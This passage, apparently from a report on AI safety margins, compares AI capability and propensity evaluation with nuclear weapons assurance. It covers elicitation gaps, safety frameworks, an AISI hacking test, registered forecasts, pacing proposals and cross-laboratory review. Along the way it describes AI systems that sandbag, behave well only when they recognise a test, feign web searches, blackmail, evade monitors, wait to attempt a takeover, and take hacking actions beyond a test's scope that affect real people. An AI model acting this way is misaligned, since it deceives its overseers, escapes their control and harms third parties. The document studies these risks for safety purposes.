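|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 15 | 1.4 | 2.7% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 168.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 172 | 8 | 0.7 | 15% | 2% |
| 12 | 179 | 1 | 0.1 | 45% | 40% |

The ratio falls below 1 after about 15 weeks. Plutonium ageing takes decades to reduce a warhead's margin by a worrying amount, so weapons scientists have time to investigate. An AI developer might have only a few months, and less if progress sped up. At 28 points a year, the model would reach 179 in six months.

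The table also shows why the committee wanted a clear definition of U. A ratio of 1.4 could mean a chance of 2.7 per cent that the model is already dangerous, or a chance more than 400 times smaller.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what an evaluation got a model to do and the most it could do. Testers may give a model too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. A model may also hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. All of these make the measured score too low, so the margin looks larger than it is, and repeating the same test would not correct the error. Testers should therefore add their best estimate of the gap to V, and include only their uncertainty about its size in U. If the gap in the example were 8 points, the model's real capability would be 173, the margin would be 7, and M/U would be 0.6 before any further progress.

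Testers can give a model better tools, more time or some extra training and see how far its score rises. The gap between the model's measured capability and what it could do is at least as large as that rise, and may be larger, since a more skilful team might get more out of the same model.

The threshold is even harder to estimate. Weapons scientists can work out the minimum yield from physics and records of old explosions, but the score at which a model becomes dangerous depends on the world around it. A model that could not break into a well-defended bank might still be able to shut down a hospital, and the threshold would rise if hospitals improved their security.

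### Two meanings of 90 per cent

The National Academies committee used an artificial example to show that two devices with the same probability of success can pose very different risks. In one batch, the devices vary because they are made to loose tolerances, and 90 per cent of them work. In the other, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 90 per cent chance that all of them work and a 10 per cent chance that none does.

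Someone who uses two devices from the varied batch has a 99 per cent chance that at least one will work. With the uniform batch the chance remains 90 per cent, however many devices they use. Stricter manufacturing would improve the varied batch, while the remedy for the uniform batch is better measurement of the material.

Copies of one AI model are much more like the uniform batch. They have the same weights, so if the model is disposed to misuse a real opportunity to take power, every copy is. The copies do not behave identically, because they receive different inputs and usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that a model will behave well with dangerous access, and assigns a second copy to check the first. If the remaining 10 per cent consisted of independent slips, the chance of both copies failing would be only 1 per cent, but if it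 is doubt about what the model is disposed to do, that chance could be 10 per cent. A different model might be a better check, to the extent that it does not share the first model's errors.

A developer who reports 90 per cent confidence should therefore explain whether the figure is an expected success rate or the developer's certainty about that rate. The committee recommended that the weapons laboratories consider stating both how often devices would succeed and how sure the laboratories were of that frequency. Specialists in rare accidents already used this format.

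### Thresholds and buffers in safety frameworks

Many leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closest to the margin in the table. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection, and sets lower "alert thresholds" for Google's tests. A model should reach an alert threshold early enough that it will not pass the critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up and this buffer becomes too small, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold.

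Google also allows for the elicitation gap. It says its tests should be conservative because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to put much more effort than Google into using its models for that. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a specified catastrophe. Meta rates a model on the strongest performance it can get with the tools available in the planned deployment, usually before adding safeguards.

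OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. While still testing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and described the steps it was taking in response. This amounts to acting when the margin M falls below U, without waiting for M to reach zero.

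These rules are far less exact than those of the weapons laboratories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

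The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert them into common minimum standards. For hacking and biological weapons they propose measuring expected harm. For each kind of attack, this is:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model, because people who can download its weights can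 remove its safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues had most success with hacking, where Google's threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold had no equivalent at Google or Anthropic, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no hacking threshold. Even for hacking, the inputs are very uncertain. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their values for success rates and the effects of different releases as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

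For AI that automates AI research, one proposal is to watch the rate of progress instead of estimating harm. The developer would measure the usual trend and check whether a new model departed from it. This is easier to audit, but it would detect the danger only after progress had begun to accelerate.

Expressing thresholds as expected harm puts different companies' margins in a common unit and makes the assumptions behind them visible. It does not make T much more certain, because N, P and h are themselves uncertain.

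### The Zero Energy test

In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lost a margin much faster than it had expected. AISI's hardest simulated computer network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy.

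AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

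The result does not mean that anyone with the public version of Astra could break into a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching or responding. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked some recent security updates.

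The test may also have understated what the models can do. AISI thinks better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so some of the apparent jump between models could be due to the test not drawing out everything the older one can do.

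AISI could not have calculated M/U from Sol's failures, because a pass-or-fail test does not show how close a model came to passing. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each run would still fail twelve independent runs in a row about 7 per cent of the time. AISI also has no scale for measuring precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than AISI's earlier networks.

Graded tests provide more warning. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol already had some success at three of them:

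| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A developer would have learned from these scores that Sol already had some capability, but the scores measure poorly how close a model is to danger. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the levels do not mark equal steps towards danger. The zeros at the top do not show how far either model is from its first success, and Sol's failures on Zero Energy leave the same doubt.

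AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Once a model has passed a capability threshold, safety depends on its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it is hard to turn into a safety margin because the refusal rate needed depends on how many times an attacker can try and how quickly OpenAI would notice.

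### Whether propensities can have margins

A safety margin requires a scale on which a higher score means greater danger, and a point on that scale where the danger begins. Capability tests provide rough scales, but researchers have no agreed scale for propensities. The experiments on blackmail showed that a Claude model could score almost perfectly on one test of misconduct and do noticeably worse in situations that looked different. The apparent size of the margin would then depend on the test chosen.

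Højmark and colleagues' grader gap is a more promising scale because it measures how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader wants. Nobody knows what gap would make a model dangerous, so there is no T with which to calculate a margin. Developers could still measure the gap throughout training and investigate if it rose. This would resemble tracking M/U for the gas bottle, the use the National Academies committee valued most, except that designers know roughly when a bottle needs replacing.

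Suppose developers agreed that a model must misuse no more than one in a million opportunities to cause a catastrophe. If a model behaved well in *n* independent trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that its rate of misuse was below about 3/*n*. They would need some three million trials without a failure to show that the model met the limit, and 30 million to show that it was ten times better. Computers could run that many, but the calculation is valid only if the trials are a fair sample of the opportunities the model will really have.

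Evaluation awareness affects propensity tests much as the elicitation gap affects capability tests, but it is harder to correct for. Testers can reduce the elicitation gap by working harder, and a single successful attack proves that a model has the capability. But a model that recognises tests could respond well in all of them and still take a real chance to seize power.

Margins are also most useful when a quantity approaches its threshold gradually. Keeping the measured rate of misconduct far below a limit would not protect against a scheming model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do otherwise.

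Google's framework reflects this difficulty. In its exploratory approach to misalignment, Google looks for a capability, the level of reasoning at which a model could undermine human control, but sets no explicit criteria for how much risk from it is acceptable. Meta plans to publish descriptions of how its models should behave, including whether they should accept being shut down, and to report how well the models comply. Those reports will show how often a model departs from its description in tests, but not how many departures would be too many.

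A safety margin in capability can partly make up for the lack of one in propensity. If a model clearly could not defeat the people and systems overseeing it, its developer would not need to know whether it would try. At the rate of progress in the hypothetical example, that margin would last a little over a year, and by then the developer would need much better evidence about the model's propensities.

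## Advancing in steps with predictions registered before each one

Developers could gather evidence about a model's propensities in small steps, an approach called *staged extrapolation*. Before each step, the developer records a prediction of how a slightly more capable model, or the same model with slightly more access, will behave. The developer then takes the step and continues only if the error was as small as claimed. Each step tests the prediction method as well as the model, so if the forecasts start to fail, the developer finds out before relying on them for anything larger.

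### Why the prediction has to come first

Suppose four successive models misbehave in 2, 4, 5 and 8 per cent of tests. A cubic curve passes through all four points exactly and gives 16 per cent for the fifth model. A straight line misses the points by up to 0.7 percentage points and gives 9.5 per cent. The perfect fit is no evidence for the cubic, because a cubic has four adjustable numbers and can fit any four points. The only way to find out which forecast is closer is to test the fifth model.

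Researchers can also adjust their explanations to fit the data without noticing. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls this postdiction, and warns that presenting it as prediction makes researchers overconfident and hides how uncertain they were. The usual remedy is a *registered prediction*, which researchers put in a timestamped record so that outsiders can check that it wasn't changed later. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how to measure language models' compliance with policies, fixed some predictions in its code before the relevant runs. It does not call this registration, because no third party could verify it, but it still reports the predictions that missed.

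### Earthquake and climate forecasts

Seismologists began a large trial of this kind in California in 2006. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) explains that competing teams forecast how many earthquakes would occur over the next five years in each of many small categories of place, time and magnitude. They could use only data from before 2006, so nobody could fit a model to the earthquakes used to test it. The project grew into the worldwide Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability.

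Helmstetter and colleagues forecast 35.4 earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.95 in the five years. According to *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009), 12 had occurred by the halfway point, compared with the 18 or so that the forecast implied. If earthquakes were independent, a count that low would happen by chance about 10 per cent of the time. Earthquakes tend to cluster, which makes low counts more common, so this was only weak evidence against the forecast. A revised version of the forecast did worse than the original over the same period.

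Later trials required a new forecast every day, under rules set out in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*. Each forecast covered squares a tenth of a degree across, and a model could use only earthquakes from before that day began. The top category included everything above magnitude 8.95, although seismologists put California's maximum between 8 and 8.5, so an earthquake as unexpected as Tohoku would still have counted against the models. The forecasts could be tested against 571 earthquakes of at least magnitude 3.95 that occurred in the region between August 2008 and August 2018. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* finds that some of the models were consistent with a decade of observations.

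These trials are a good test of models for moderate earthquakes, which are common enough to distinguish good models from bad ones, but they provide much less evidence about the largest earthquakes. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 2010 was one of the few big ones in the decade. However many magnitude 4 earthquakes a model forecast successfully, that wouldn't show it had the right maximum magnitude.

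Climate scientists can score old projections because journals published them on a known date. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and ten were consistent with it. Some of the others had assumed the wrong emissions, which is a mistake about what people would do rather than how the atmosphere works. Judged by how much warming they projected for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 of the 17 were consistent. An AI developer could separate errors in the same way by registering how a model will behave under stated conditions and checking afterwards whether those conditions held.

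### What researchers have predicted about AI

The best-known early forecasts concerned capability. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The programming forecasts were mostly close, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. The report also described a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

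Anthropic researchers have since tried to forecast rare misbehaviour. A model might respond safely to all 1,000 requests in a test and then fail when it receives millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, even if it did not produce one in the test. They then extrapolate from these estimates to the probability for the worst request among millions.

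Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a sixth. The exponent should therefore be about −4.2 for the worst request in 10,000 and −3.5 for the worst in 100,000, which is a chance of roughly one in 3,000.

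Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. They also tested power-seeking and self-preservation with multiple-choice questions, varying the instructions that set the model's job. The forecasts did well there too, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act.

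These successes involve only a change in scale. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and they never went beyond a thousandfold increase. Their method could help a developer estimate how often millions of ordinary users will encounter a known problem. But they did not study what happens when the kind of request changes, as it would if a model had a real opportunity to seize power.

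Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict something closer to behaviour in the critical regime. They scored 13 existing models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores to get a combined score for each model. They compared these combined scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, counting a case as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective without a monitor catching it. The correlation between a model's combined score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. For individual models in particular kinds of scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

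Results from the shorter tests clearly help predict results from the longer simulations. The measured correlation was 0.84, but with only 13 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. A correlation can help rank models, but it doesn't give the next model's failure rate. The tests and simulations were also both run in safe conditions, so a model that recognised it was being tested could have behaved well in both.

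### A registered forecast of misconduct

In March 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI publicly registered predictions of how often an upcoming model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took real conversations between users and earlier models, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They counted how many of the new replies fell into each of 20 categories, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool, and used these rates to predict the rates after release. They improved the simulation and updated the predictions in April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

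The main hypothesis was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It did better where behaviour had changed substantially, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5.

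The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product, and estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. Separating the errors this way, as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate models, gives the developer something specific to fix.

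Registration also exposed mistakes that readers might otherwise have missed. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the registered figures, both of which had made its method look better. The team corrected the errors, published the results at each stage, and stopped treating one apparently successful comparison as confirmed.

Starting simulations from real conversations reduced evaluation awareness. When another copy of a model was asked whether a record came from a test, it said yes for at least 98.9 per cent of records from conventional tests but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. However, Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also don't contain opportunities that only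 a new kind of access would create.

Registered forecasts of a coming model's propensities seem very rare. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) makes 11 predictions about models due between May and October 2026, each with a result that would refute it. They test, among other ideas, whether training for helpfulness makes models too eager to give advice when someone mainly needs sympathy. The researchers recorded these predictions only internally. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used a public registry, and its protocol ran on six models released afterwards, but it aimed to stop researchers from choosing whichever model settings gave the result they wanted. None of these forecasts concerns what a model would do with a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

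### What a registration could contain

A useful registration has to be specific enough to fail. The following example is hypothetical.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Tasks per 100,000 in which the model uses access that its instructions forbid |
| Model and conditions | The developer's next model, on 100,000 programming tasks from its own staff, with the present tools and monitoring |
| Prediction | 12, with a 90 per cent interval from 6 to 24 |
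| Baseline | 20, the current model's rate |
| Scoring rule | Negative log-likelihood, in which lower is better |
| If the count falls outside the interval | Give the model no further access until the developer has explained the miss and a revised method has passed a new registered test |
| If the count exceeds 40 | Withdraw the model from these tasks |

Williams and colleagues used the same scoring rule:

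Score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

K is the number of bad outcomes, N is the number of tasks, and p is the predicted rate. If the count were 13, the forecast of 12 would score 129.4 and the baseline of 20 would score 130.7. This difference means the forecast gave the actual result about four times the probability that the baseline did.

One accurate prediction could be luck, so the developer should register predictions for many quantities. If it registered 20 well-calibrated 90 per cent intervals, about 18 should contain the outcome. Five or more misses would happen only about 4 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. But the errors may well be correlated, since a single flaw in the simulation could spoil several predictions at once.

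The baseline matters because some predictions are too easy to get right. A developer that predicted "no catastrophe" at every step would be right until a catastrophe happened. To earn trust, the developer needs to correctly predict changes that someone who expected no change would miss.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner once proposed a far stricter test. Before approving a model, the government would give its developer hundreds of varied prompts. The developer would have to predict the probability of each possible next word without running the model, and could use help only from AIs whose outputs it could predict equally well. Anyone who passed would probably understand the model in detail, and that understanding might extend to situations where nobody had a track record. Turner thought the test might be impossible to pass for a long time, and suggested that even a two-layer network with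 6.3 million weights would take serious effort. Turner no longer endorses the proposal, having concluded that pretraining very large language models is not inherently dangerous.

### Proposals to pace development

Staged extrapolation requires time between steps, and competing companies have little reason to allow that time. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). By December, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic had each published ideas about what to measure.

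Pachocki proposes that developers agree on shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit and milestone.

Pachocki expects important new abilities as the loss approaches 0.70, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". That expectation is too vague to score as a forecast. The plan would be much closer to staged extrapolation if, before each limit, developers also had to register which abilities and propensities they expected to find.

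Measuring steps by loss does have an advantage over measuring them by time. Suppose each step allowed loss to fall by 0.02. At the rates that Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI, a step would have taken about 11 months before February 2026 but seven weeks afterwards. A rule that made each step a year long would have allowed a much larger fall in loss per step after the acceleration.

Comparing losses between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. For example, if two models have the same total loss of 900 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would appear to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing the total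 loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets out three of his objections. The first is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it could stop the weaker of two models first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on a broad measure of capability, at 137 to o3's 149. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made a similar argument about laws that assume AI advances mainly through larger-scale pretraining.

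Kaplan also argues that a company could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might have to inspect the training code and data to find a subtler one.

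Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

He therefore wants developers to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could support proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access.

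Kaplan's measures are closer to what makes a model dangerous, but they may be harder to trust. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability during a test. Loss is probably harder for a model to fake, even if the developer can manipulate it. The two proposals are compatible, since Pachocki's limits would also use measurements other than loss.

Staged extrapolation and a limit on AI progress both have to deal with progress that builds up during a pause. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic worries companies held at a limit would spend the time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues add that if someone then lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. This is a serious problem for staged extrapolation, because the next step would be much larger than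 any on which developers had tested their forecasts. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, because it would give people more time, but they would like it much more if it also restricted the discovery of better training methods. Raising the limit gradually would also help, provided companies kept to it when they knew how to go further.

### Whether safe steps can cover the last one

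A developer's forecasts could be right at every safe step and wrong at the first dangerous one. The imaginary system that attempts a takeover once it estimates a 23 per cent chance of success would match a daily forecast of good behaviour 22 times in a row. Even if all the steps were equally risky, a developer with 20 successes in a row could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 14 per cent of such steps fail. The step into the critical regime would also differ from the earlier ones, because it would be the first to give the system a real chance of takeover.

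The natural reply is to take smaller steps. Suppose a behaviour f changes smoothly with x, which could be a model's capability or the amount of access it has. A developer who knows the present value and slope can predict f after a step of size h. The error will be at most

½Mh²

where M is the greatest curvature of f along the step. Halving the step cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. Small steps also give the developer more chances to notice errors that are growing, and a mistake is likely to do less harm.

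The calculation works only if developers know M, which they cannot learn from a record of successful steps. The imaginary system's rate of takeover attempts stays at zero and then jumps, so no finite M applies and even a tiny step could cross the threshold. To rely on small steps, developers would need an independent reason to believe that behaviour could not change so sharply.

They could also look for something inside the model that changes more gradually than its behaviour. In the grokking experiment, the procedure for adding numbers developed steadily before accuracy jumped. A developer who could read the imaginary system's estimate of its chances could register predictions about that estimate, and would see it rise long before day 23. The developer would still not know how high the estimate had to be before the system acted.

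Developers have more control over access than over capability. They can separately raise a model's spending limit, the number of copies it may run, or the time between human checks, and they can make each increase small. As long as they can take the access back, a wrong forecast only sets them back, and they can improve the method. Staged extrapolation therefore supports expanding revocable access much better than it supports the first grant of irrevocable power.

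## Independent laboratories that check each other

A developer that judges whether its own forecasts were good enough for it to continue has a financial interest in the answer. Its staff may also miss a mistake because they all learned the same methods. The American nuclear weapons programme deals with both problems by having two rival laboratories examine each other's warheads.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

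The US national laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore each design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Without explosive tests, they rely heavily on simulation, but they use different computer codes and physics models, including different equations for how plutonium responds to pressure. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that no code reproduces a warhead perfectly, so a result that two different codes agree on is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. When the results differ, the teams look for the reason and come to understand the physics better.

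Congress set the terms of the system in section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*. Every year the head of each laboratory must assess the weapons for which that laboratory is responsible. Two kinds of team can challenge the assessment:

- A *dual validation team* consists of experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. The team must have access to all inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, make its own calculations, and pursue its own experiments.
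- A *red team* includes experts from both of the other laboratories. It challenges the responsible laboratory's assessment and any dual validation team's evaluation.

Red teams are compulsory, but the head of NNSA, the agency in charge of the stockpile, can choose whether to set up dual validation teams. Each laboratory head must summarise the findings of both kinds of team in a report to senior officials by 1 December and state whether any problem makes an underground nuclear test necessary.

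Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, describes the procedure in *Developing the Annual Assessment*. That summer, Wallace heard from the red team, Livermore's independent assessment teams and the managers of each warhead before signing a letter to the president. Once the letter leaves Los Alamos, nobody can change its specifics.

The most thorough check took place in 1996 and 1997, when two separate teams each reviewed the design, test history and inspection record of the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The programme then replaced this kind of review with smaller ones that people found less cumbersome. Since 2008, each laboratory director has also asked a team at the other laboratory to assess each weapon using the team's own models. The team reports only to the director who requested the assessment, and no funding depends on the result. Some current and former directors think this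 arrangement works because neither laboratory wins or loses.

### What the reviews caught

Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, and about half involve only its own staff. Several of the most useful findings came from outsiders. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety signal that Sandia's in-house reviewers had missed. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study plutonium ageing, and both design laboratories adopted it. Los Alamos and Livermore also settled some long-standing differences about plutonium by comparing how well their approaches fitted the data. The 2015 committee thought that explosive tests would have revealed few, if any, of these problems.

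Competition between designs had gone less well. In a contest to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting that included defence officials. Both designs improved, but the public criticism caused resentment that had not faded by 2015. Congress then cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype, so neither learned whether its design was practical to manufacture.

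The committee heard other worries too. Staff increasingly move between the two design laboratories, and officials encourage the laboratories to share codes, which could make them less independent. Sandia has no American counterpart that can check the full range of its work. The Air Force or Navy sometimes decided not to fix a problem that reviewers had found.

The committee concluded that, without nuclear testing, strong peer review and design competition give more confidence in the stockpile than would otherwise be possible. It based this on its own experience and on examples from the laboratories, but nobody can count the errors that both laboratories missed.

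### Four kinds of independence

An outside check can be independent in four ways. *Financial independence* means the checkers lose nothing by reporting bad news. *Access* means they can examine whatever the developer can. *Independence of method* means they use their own tests and assumptions, and *freedom to publish* means the developer cannot suppress or alter their findings. The table gives rough scores for the weapons laboratories and several checks on AI.

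| Check | Money | Access | Method | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore checking Los Alamos | High: the government funds both | High: all inspection and test data | High: its own codes and physics models | Low: the work is secret, though senior officials receive a summary |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | High: taxpayers fund it | Medium: it has tested models with safeguards off, but relies on developers to supply them | High: it builds its own test networks | High: it publishes its own incident reports |
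| METR | High: it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment | Varies from a single document to employee-like access | Medium: its own tests, but many scores come from the developer | Varies: Anthropic could veto some reviews but not others |
| Apollo Research | Medium: charitable grants, plus work with developers | High in joint projects, such as its study of o3 during training | High: it designs tests for scheming | Medium: it often publishes with a developer's staff as co-authors |
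| Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other in 2025 | Low: they compete for customers | Low: released models, with no view of how the other company trained them | Medium: each used its own tests | High: both published their results |

In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in simulated situations, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which prevented many false answers but made the models less useful. It is somewhat reassuring that a company would rate a rival's model above its own. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have prevented their release.

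AISI and Anthropic came closer to the weapons laboratories' practice when they each investigated an incident at AISI and published separate analyses in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope of a hacking test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The difference matters because the effects of better training might carry over to the critical regime, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not. Someone who read only one analysis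 might not have known how uncertain the explanation was.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities they could use without being noticed) and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that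 evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.

METR published its response in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

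Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

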